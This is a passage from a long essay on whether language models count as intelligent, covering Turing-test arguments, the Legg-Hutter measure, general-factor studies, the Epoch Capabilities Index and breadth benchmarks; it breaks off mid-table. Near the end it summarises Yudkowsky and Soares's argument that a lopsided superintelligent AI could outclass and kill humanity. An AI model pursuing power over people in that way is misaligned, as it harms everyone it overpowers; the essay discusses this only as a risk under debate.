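Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who thinks AGI arrived when machines gained language, has a more direct reason for thinking that intelligence doesn't require neurons. He thinks intelligence is fundamentally prediction. An animal survives by anticipating what will happen next and what its own actions will change, and engineers train language models to predict the next piece of a text. A system that has learned something about heat can more easily predict how the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, so it..." continues. In his essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, he concludes that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense".

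Not every good predictor is intelligent, though. A printed tide table predicts tides better than most sailors can. A model differs from a tide table in the range of things it can predict and in how well it handles cases unlike those in its training data. Legg and Hutter or Chollet would want to measure these same things, so the theory explains how a machine could be intelligent but not how intelligent any particular machine is.

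Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024) proposes judging animals, plants and language models alike by how far they show certain "symptoms of intelligence". One advantage is that a candidate can have some symptoms and lack others.

### Does the bar keep moving?

Many people stopped seeing skill at chess as a sure sign of intelligence once computers could play well. Much the same happened with Go, professional exams and mathematical olympiads. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". If critics set a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one, no machine can ever count as intelligent.

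Gilestro thinks people have treated animals the same way. When crows made tools, sceptics called it instinct, then conditioning, then a narrow adaptation. His most extreme case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written them. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her and certified that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and it's hard to see what poem could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in debates about AI resembles the wrong done to Wheatley.

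His remedy is to ask sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds. Their answer must describe a test that someone could run, and a person or animal that passed it would have to count as intelligent too.

Changing the test for intelligence can be reasonable, however. Before Deep Blue, people might have guessed that beating the world chess champion would take general intelligence. Deep Blue did it but could do nothing else, so chess turned out to be a worse test than people had thought. Gilestro accepts that a single such revision may be justified, but he objects to sceptics who revise every test after a machine passes it.

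People can also make the standard for intelligence easier to meet. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics include tasks that involve moving a body. On Leiter Reports, someone compared their argument to announcing that we have achieved flight after firing a projectile from a huge cannon and measuring its path against a bird's.

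A contract may eventually force someone to settle on a definition of AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement that gives Microsoft certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must then verify the claim.

The complaint that sceptics keep moving the bar is a good argument against some of them, but it isn't evidence that machines are intelligent, because a sceptic who keeps changing the test might still be right that they aren't.

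### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test with no intelligence at all. Its makers work out every conversation that could take place within the time limit and store a sensible reply for each point in a table. The machine would seem as intelligent as the people who wrote the table, but it would only look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply.

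Nobody could build such a machine. Suppose an interrogator can say any of a thousand things at each turn. Four turns, about as many as fit into one of Jones and Bergen's games, allow 1,000⁴, or a trillion, conversations. Twenty-seven turns allow 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Language models don't work this way either. Gilestro notes that one version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to at least 4,000 gigabytes. The model is too small to contain the text, so it must use patterns that make storing most of the text unnecessary. Models certainly still memorise particular passages and test questions. Compression also isn't the same as understanding, since a program that zips a file exploits patterns in it too.

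The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the lookup table as an objection to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, considers the table's size irrelevant. He argues that if an unintelligent system could in principle produce all the right answers, intelligence can't simply consist in producing them. He adds that language models prove such a system needn't be bigger than the universe.

Maudlin is right that the example refutes any *definition* of intelligence as giving the right answers. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that right answers are *evidence* of intelligence. Wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though a street cleaner can also wet it. Calling language models a real-life example of an unintelligent system assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

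### Does it matter how an answer was produced?

Maudlin's other argument is stronger. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had spent years making imitation apples, and that some might be on the shelf, you would have to look more closely. Similarly, we know that another person has a human brain, and that engineers built language models by training them on what people write. Maudlin thinks ignoring this difference would be a mistake, because inference to the best explanation should use all the available information.

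It can be rational to draw different conclusions from identical behaviour if your starting beliefs differ. Suppose you start out 99% sure that a person is intelligent and only 1% sure that a machine is. Both then do something that is 20 times as likely if they are intelligent. By the rules of probability, you should now be almost certain about the person but only about 17% sure about the machine. If the machine then passes a separate test that an intelligent system is 100 times as likely to pass, you should be about 95% sure that it is intelligent. Neither result would change the estimate of someone who started at 0%.

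Gilestro agrees that evidence about how a system works should count, but argues that it should count for machines as well as against them. Researchers trained one model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet they could read from its internal activity which squares held which pieces. Another network learned to do a kind of arithmetic with a small algorithm based on trigonometry, not a stored list of sums. Such findings count against the idea that models only copy surface patterns. They don't settle whether a model understands anything, since the Othello model may track the board only because this helps it predict moves.

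He also imagines finding the same language model on an alien probe, with no record of how anyone made it. Many people would probably take its intelligence more seriously. How a model was made is evidence, but this example suggests we may give it too much weight.

A more basic complaint is that the argument in *Nature* begs the question. Its opponents deny that producing intelligent-looking answers is enough for intelligence, so citing more such answers as proof that models are intelligent would assume the point in dispute.

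The charge applies to one of Chen and colleagues' examples. They say that people would regard something that answered any question accurately as profoundly intelligent, even if it never moved. Block's table would also answer accurately, and Maudlin doesn't regard it as intelligent. But the rest of their case doesn't assume that intelligence consists of behaviour. Behaviour is the main evidence we have about the intelligence of crows and other people, and it can also support a conclusion about machines.

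Sceptics can argue in a circle as well. Gilestro's example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that intelligence involves processing meanings and that language models process only the form of a text. If we accept both claims, language models aren't intelligent, whatever they do. To avoid the circle, Floridi would have to say how a model that processed meanings would behave differently.

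### What exactly would be intelligent?

A commenter on Leiter Reports responded to the question of whether a model is intelligent by asking, "what is the 'it'?" A dog is clearly one animal, but it's much less clear whether GPT-5 is one thing or each conversation with it is a separate thing. The commenter suspected that companies had drawn these lines for marketing, and that there might be nothing there but a lot of electrical activity. Someone replied drily that they had been assuming that language models exist, "as opposed to in 1926".

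The retort is fair, but in practice the answer can depend on what we test. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test when instructed to adopt a persona and did much worse with different instructions. Strictly speaking, the model and its persona passed together. Jones and Bergen doubt that this matters, since engineers could train the persona into the model, and models are so flexible partly because they are easy to redirect.

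Gilestro notes that people use "language model" to mean several things, including the raw model after its first training on text, the version trained to chat, and a system with tools and memory built around the model. He makes hardly any claims about the raw model's intelligence, and his strongest claims are about complete systems. Biologists similarly distinguish a single ant from its colony, which can solve problems that no ant could solve alone.

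The choice matters especially for Chollet, who treats intelligence as a property of the learner. If the learner is the whole training process, it has used an enormous amount of text. A finished model that picks up a new game from three examples in a conversation may look very efficient, but only because its earlier training now counts as built-in knowledge. Anyone placing AI on the spectrum should say which of these they mean, though the difficulty of choosing doesn't imply that none of them is intelligent.

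### What researchers call intelligent

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. In the survey, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems based on similar technology would be.

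About 56% of students were willing to call current systems intelligent, the highest share of any group, compared with 23% of senior researchers. Respondents also chose which criteria mattered for their own use of the word and which ones current systems lacked.

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
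| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 74% | 32% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

In another question, researchers chose which living things and machines on a list were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose humans. Cats and ants both got more votes than any machine, and language models came between ants and amoebas. The result shows only that more researchers were willing to use the word "intelligent" for ants than for language models. It doesn't show that they consider ants cleverer than ChatGPT, because they weren't asked how intelligent each thing is.

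Some respondents disliked having to answer yes or no because they think intelligence comes in degrees. The sample was self-selected and mostly Western and academic, and the answers are about models from almost two years ago. The respondents' verdict may change sooner than their criteria. Most cared about coping with new situations and not about having a body, so better performance on unfamiliar problems could change many of their minds.

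### Intelligence without consciousness

The 35% who tied intelligence to consciousness have a different reason for doubt. Intelligence, as Legg and Hutter or Chollet define it, is about what a system can achieve or learn, while consciousness is about whether it experiences anything, such as pain or the colour red. A machine could in principle have a great deal of either without the other, which is why Gilestro limits his argument to intelligence.

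Some people don't separate intelligence from feeling. Turing discussed the objection of the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wouldn't accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard we couldn't know that anyone else thinks, since we never feel another person's feelings. This is a good answer to someone who demands proof of feelings before calling anything intelligent, but it doesn't show that a machine that writes good sonnets must have feelings.

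The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, also mixes the two. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies convince people outside that someone in the room speaks the language. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Gilestro gives the standard reply that the whole room might understand even if the man doesn't, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Much of the example's appeal comes from imagining how it would feel to be the man, which is a question about experience. Block's lookup table example doesn't depend on this, because the table seems to lack any ability to work things out.

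One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that we ask about human intelligence largely to decide whether to give models moral consideration, perhaps even the vote. The commenter concluded that models don't have human intelligence, because society will refuse to give them these things out of convenience. But how society treats models can't change how well they solve problems. Supporters of machine intelligence can make the reverse mistake and infer personhood from intelligence. Agüera y Arcas's essay draws lessons from language models about understanding, intelligence and personhood together, but evidence that a model understands a sentence isn't yet evidence that it is a person.

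## Can all minds be ranked on a single scale?

We can put machines on the same spectrum as crows and people without knowing where on it they belong. Anyone who thinks AI is, or soon will be, smarter than us seems to assume that we could in principle rank a crow, a person and a language model by intelligence. This assumption is the linear model, and some of the best-known writers on superintelligence have relied on it.

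### The scale in Bostrom and Kurzweil

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that predictions about how fast AI will improve often depend on the linear model, although the model itself concerns only the order of minds. Drawing a curve of machine intelligence rising exponentially means putting intelligence on the vertical axis, which treats it as having only one dimension.

Bostrom's 2014 book describes such a climb. AI starts far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", reaches it, later matches the combined ability of all humanity, and then far exceeds it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told a similar story in 2005. He expected engineers to combine methods, making narrow AI steadily less narrow.

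Neither writer thought humans were best at everything. Bostrom points out that bats interpret sonar better than we do and calculators beat us at arithmetic. He still puts them below us, because they can't do most of what people do. So the linear model allows for odd strengths and weaknesses, as long as they add up to an overall level.

Ranking minds on a single scale works well enough when the differences are huge. We can tell without a formula that a person is more intelligent than a lamprey. It's much harder to compare two minds when each is far better than the other at something important.

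### "There is no ladder"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that increases from a mouse to a genius to a superintelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. Zoologists have found many differences in how these animals think, but they have no single measure for ranking them. Kelly says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways.

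Kelly thinks that there are many kinds of thinking, each with its own degrees, and that a mind is a mixture of these kinds.

He also makes a weaker argument, comparing the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish rise into reptiles and finally into humans. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long. But that is true of elephants and mice, and we can still rank them by weight. The list of eight animals is more persuasive, because nobody has found a scale that ranks minds the way weight ranks bodies.

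A machine that did everything better than every person would clearly be smarter than people, so Kelly goes too far in concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He rules out such a machine based on a prediction about engineering, that every design involves trade-offs and so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. The same may turn out to be true of thinking, though that prediction looked safer in 2017, before language models became so broad.

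### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider has tried to describe the kind of AI that doesn't fit on a single scale. In a forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument", she uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both superintelligence in the usual sense and what she calls savant systems, which are superhuman at some things and much worse than ordinary people at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that she counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as savant systems.

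Schneider's savant systems never go through a stage of being about as capable as a person at everything. Engineers would have to make today's chatbots worse at some things and better at others to get something that resembled a normal person. The usual view is that AI will reach this human-like stage before pulling ahead, which would give people a warning. Schneider cautions that anyone who waits for AI to act just like us before worrying about superintelligence could be caught off guard.

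A defender of the linear model can accept nearly all of this. Hikers who reach a summit must all pass the three-quarter mark, but they can take different paths. Similarly, an AI could reach a human *level* of intelligence with a pattern of abilities very unlike a human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise this defence themselves and reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

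They are also uneasy about the word "savant", because people have often used it to stereotype autistic people. They instead call an intelligence "familiar" if it thinks like us and "strange" if it doesn't. These terms describe resemblance, not quality. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to most people than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either, because it has no evolutionary history and no need to find food or a mate. An intelligence can also be familiar in its behavior but strange in how it works, as with a chatbot that passes the Turing test by talking like a person but may process language very differently.

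If a machine's intelligence is very different from ours, we should expect it to make mistakes that people wouldn't. Researchers can make an image-recognition program badly misidentify a photograph it had identified correctly, by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such failures as proof that these programs understand nothing, but later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the failures to optical illusions, which can make straight lines look bent to people but which we don't take as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

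If intelligence has many dimensions, a machine that makes a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, reveals little more than a blind spot, whereas that one mistake might be enough to rank it far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. By the same reasoning, a model that does well on an IQ test has shown only that it can do IQ tests.

This could excuse any failure, since a defender of AI can call every one strange. The best protection is to count how often the system fails. A single error like the poodle is little evidence, but a system that often fails at an important kind of task is bad at that task, even if its reasons for failing are alien to us.

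### Who decides what counts?

The main argument against the linear model is that it is hard to decide how much weight each ability should get, just as it is when comparing the fitness of a weightlifter and a marathon runner. To give a mind a single score, we would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56 and an about equally plausible Model Y that gives the same system a very different score.

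Suppose we score a language model and a person from 0 to 100 on four abilities.

| Invented scores | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 30 |
| Physical skill | 10 | 90 |
| Learning on the job | 20 | 80 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **53.75** | **55** |
| **Total with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2** | **61.5** | **49** |

With equal weights, the person is slightly ahead. With the same scores but weights of 30% each for knowledge and mathematics and 20% each for the other two, the model wins easily. If the weights stay equal within each pair, the model leads once knowledge and mathematics together make up about 51% of the total.

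Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how we divide up the abilities. Suppose we split knowledge into law and medicine, and the scores for each are the same as they were for knowledge. There are now five abilities, and the model wins 62 to 48. If we had split physical skill into balance and dexterity instead, the person would have won 62 to 45. Nobody knows the true number of mental abilities, so we can't say which calculation is fair.

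Averaging is a choice too. We could instead rate a mind by its weakest ability, and then the person would win 20 to 10.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that ranking minds by the tasks people care about just builds in a preference for our own species. Apes are bad at spelling, but why should spelling count for more than what apes are good at? People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and our plans fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Judging a language model by how well it folds laundry is about as fair as a dolphin judging us by how well we do in the ocean.

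This argument is strong against a precise score, but the linear model only requires a rough ranking. Economists can't say exactly how to weight rent against bread in a price index, but they can still tell whether prices have doubled. If nearly every sensible weighting puts a person above a mouse, that ranking is solid enough. Chilson and Schwitzgebel assert that a very different Model Y will always be available, but they don't construct one for particular cases, and doing so for mice would be hard.

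Changing the weights can easily change where a language model ranks, as the invented scores show. The weighting argument against a single scale is therefore strongest for language models, the minds people most want to rank.

A purpose can also determine how much each ability counts. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis has good reason to ignore physical balance, which matters to a removal firm. Each can rank a model against a person for its own needs, but the ranking would compare their suitability for a particular job rather than their minds as a whole.

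### A formula for every possible mind

The most serious attempt at a single scale tries to avoid human preferences altogether. Their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments led Legg and Hutter to this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Mathematically, it's a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
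- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only include environments where the total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
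- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, the agent is a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The environment consists of the coins and the rule for paying out. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

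There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligence involves preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and makes the next one 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an IQ test.

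The weights strongly favor simple environments. If a simple environment has a complexity of 3 bits and a more complex one has 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001 across the two. A generalist that gets half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.06, or 64 times as much. This is why Deep Blue, which is superb in the fairly complex environment of chess but useless in countless simpler ones, has a very low universal intelligence.

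Legg and Hutter say that their measure allows direct comparisons "between different agents on a single scale". An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

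People have no clear place on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human brain is quite specialised, since much of it processes information from our particular senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Their formula may be free of human bias, but its scores might conflict with nearly everyone's view of which minds are impressive.

Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments instead. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less,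 even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

### How much depends on the reference machine

The formula also contains a hidden choice, because a program's length depends on the language it's written in. Sorting a list takes one word in a language with a built-in sort command and many lines in a language without one. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an idealised computer called the reference machine determines the language. Changing this machine changes which environments count as simple, and therefore how much weight each one gets.

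For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Switching machines requires at most a translation program of fixed length, so no description gets longer by more than that amount. An extra 20 bits is negligible in a description a trillion bits long, but in the formula it cuts an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for very intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that without a restriction of this kind, the effect can be as bad as possible.

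One of their proofs starts with AIXI, the agent with the highest score on some reference machine. They define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward forever. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. AIXI drops from the most intelligent agent possible to one of the least intelligent, although its behavior hasn't changed.

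Conversely, for any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, we can choose a reference machine that gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. Even an agent that does nothing can score almost perfectly if most of the weight goes to an environment that punishes any action. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence as the formula measures it is "entirely subjective".

They deliberately chose perverse reference machines, which they call unnatural. Results from badly chosen machines don't show that intelligence is subjective, and nobody has shown that two sensible reference machines would rank a language model and a person differently. But nobody knows how to define "sensible" without making another choice. We could require that a reference machine need only a short program to imitate some standard machine, and vice versa, but then we would have to choose the standard. An earlier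 attempt to find a natural machine mathematically also failed.

The arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about therefore remain. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) makes this explicit by defining a family of intelligence measures, one for each way of assigning non-negative weights to environments. Legg and Hutter's formula is the best known of these.

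A runner who is both stronger and fitter than another ranks higher however we weight strength and fitness. But Leike and Hutter prove that if we include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent can do at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. This is because for any agent, there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish anything else. One mind can therefore outrank another regardless of the weights only if we limit which environments count. The phrase "domains of interest" is essential to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it sets such a limit.

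### The general factor in people

The case for a single scale can be empirical rather than mathematical. If abilities rise and fall together in practice, the choice of weights matters much less. A child who is ahead of a classmate in every subject will have the better average whatever weight the school gives each one.

Human mental abilities are correlated to some extent, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel refer to poor correlations between different intellectual skills and rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have a number of more specific abilities. They understate the evidence for *g*. But *g* typically leaves more than half of the variation in people's scores unexplained, so a brilliant mathematician may still be unable to learn languages.

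Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson suggested that test scores go together because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also draw on. So *g* doesn't have to be a single thing in the head. Running and swimming times might be related in the same way, because both sports need a good heart and lungs, even though no single organ makes people athletic in general.

Even if *g* is real, it wouldn't carry over to machines. People who do well on an IQ test usually do well at other things too, but we can't assume the same of a machine. Legg and Hutter imagine a machine made up of separate programs for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

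### A general factor in language models

Language models also have a general factor, and it looks even stronger than the one in humans. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews attempts to find it with factor analysis. Factor analysis models each test score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus some error, and is used to find the abilities that best explain which scores rise and fall together.

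Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the researchers described three abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models. They tried to sort the tests into categories from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and reading, but these didn't fit the data. Instead, one factor influenced every test and accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues used a related method on 77 models and found that a single component explained about 80%.

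Kearns doubts that this factor is anything like intelligence. Language models vary enormously in size, and bigger ones tend to be better at nearly everything. If children aged four to eighteen all took the same set of tests, the older ones would have bigger vocabularies, run faster and do harder sums. A statistician who didn't know their ages would find a strong general factor, but it would mostly measure growing up, and even shoe size would correlate with it.

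Model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample. But when Kearns used a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the more specific abilities that replaced it predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than a rival method did. The three studies Kearns reviews cover AI models from 2024 or earlier, and companies have changed their training methods a great deal since then.

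### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index from the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single number by combining its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. This lets Epoch compare a new model with an old one even if they never took the same tests.

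Epoch set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110.

By this measure, AI has improved quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the current leaders are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

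The problem of weights appears in real scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that an earlier pair of leading models swap ranks depending on the type of work.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Someone who wants proofs and someone who wants software could reasonably disagree about which model is more capable. Epoch also recalculates all the scores as new results come in. By late October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* was reporting 166 for Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

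Other organisations weight fields differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 11 fields where they think the best AI is most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

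Still, these disputes are about models with similar scores. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are both well ahead of GPT-5, and a modest change in the weights is unlikely to reverse that. A single scale seems to work quite well for comparing generations of language models.

### From comparing models to comparing models with people

A shared factor among models is good evidence that progress has been broad, because their scores wouldn't rise together if models were improving at one thing at a time. It also lets us roughly predict a model's results on some tests from its results on others.

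It doesn't follow that people belong on the same scale. Cars with powerful engines tend to accelerate faster, pull heavier loads and climb steeper hills, so one number might sum up a car's performance fairly well. A horse would score very low, even though it can jump a fence and none of the cars can. The number works for cars because they are built alike, and it doesn't sum up what a horse can do.

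There's also a statistical reason for caution. Factor analysis works with differences between scores, so if every model in a sample gets zero on some task, such as tying a shoelace, that task has no effect on the general factor. The method therefore can't detect a weakness that all the models share. But if people find the task easy, we would want to know about that weakness when comparing models with people.

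We could give a person the tests in Epoch's index and calculate a score. The person would do badly on any test that requires expert knowledge of many fields, and would get no credit for abilities the tests leave out. Hong's results suggest how misleading it could be to compare that score with a model's. Epoch gave six models, including the top two in its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

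Some researchers would rather drop the idea of a hidden trait. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead, meaning how widely and reliably a system performs. The paper points out that a plain average can change arbitrarily with the choice of tasks and hides important differences. Two systems might have the same average even though one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. The paper therefore proposes arranging tasks by difficulty to see where each system succeeds.

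This describes a system better than one number does, and it avoids a lot of fruitless argument about what intelligence is. But comparing different kinds of mind is still a problem, because what is difficult for one may be easy for another. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend in a crowd is the other way round. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources needed to solve a task, but these depend on who or what is solving it.

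### Outclassed without a ranking

Critics of the linear model sometimes treat it as the basis for all worry about superintelligence. They suggest that if no mind can be smarter than another overall, there's nothing to fear from a machine that is smarter than us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill us all, respond on the book's website. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer no. They also accept that more computing power won't always produce a smarter AI, and that more intelligence won't always bring more power.

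They don't find this reassuring. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, worked out how to reach the moon. A squirrel's memory for acorns and a bat's sonar don't change that. Similarly, an AI could have peculiar weaknesses and still be far more capable than we are.

The reply works because outclassing someone takes only a large enough advantage in the abilities that decide the outcome, not a higher overall score. If a company and a machine compete to design a drug, only the abilities useful for designing drugs matter, and the machine might be far better at those. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree, since they think a lopsided hyperintelligence is much more likely than a machine that beats us at virtually everything.

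Much of the gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees may come from techniques passed down over generations rather than from better individual minds, which complicates the comparison. This may not be very reassuring, however, because language models learn from what people have written and so start out with a good part of that inheritance.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also describing what *could* happen if companies keep building more capable AI. Their reply doesn't support the claim that it has already happened. Just after their "no", they add that there are levels AI hasn't reached.

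## Do large models know and combine more than any person?

An index that compares models with each other doesn't show whether a model knows more than people do. Noah Smith compares AI with people directly in an essay republished by Asia Times. He writes that a person can be an expert in one or two complex subjects, while an AI can be an expert in all of them at once. He adds that an AI can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of the main conclusions.

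This question covers several abilities: answering exam questions in every field, working out what a field has found, connecting facts from different fields, and discovering something new. A model might have the earlier abilities in this list without the later ones, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The answer also depends on which humans we compare the model with, since a person with a search engine can do things that the same person can't do from memory, and a team can do more still.

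### Exams in every subject

The best-known test of breadth, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Specialists wrote the questions, and the short answers are easy to mark but hard to find with a quick web search. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong. When they released the exam in early 2025, the best models scored below 10%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5%, according to *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

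It's hard to imagine a person getting close to that. Suppose the exam had 100 subjects of equal size, and someone got 90% in two of them and 5% in the rest. Their total would be 6.7%. But a team of 100 specialists, each scoring 80% in their own subject, would get 80% and easily beat the model. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model could know more than any one person and still know less than people do collectively.

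In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology, so the team of specialists would also lose marks where the official answer is wrong.

An older test, GPQA, includes a proper human comparison. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Rein and colleagues, 2023). People who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right. Clever people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25%. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 39%. By late 2025 the leading models scored more than 90% on a carefully checked subset of the questions. Experts recruited by OpenAI had scored about 70% on that subset.

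On graduate-level science questions, models now outscore both non-specialists using a search engine and specialists working alone. This is strong evidence that they have broad knowledge, at least of the kind exam questions can test.

Exams usually give no credit for admitting ignorance, which raises the relative score of a system that always guesses. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer questions correctly but declined more often.

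| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
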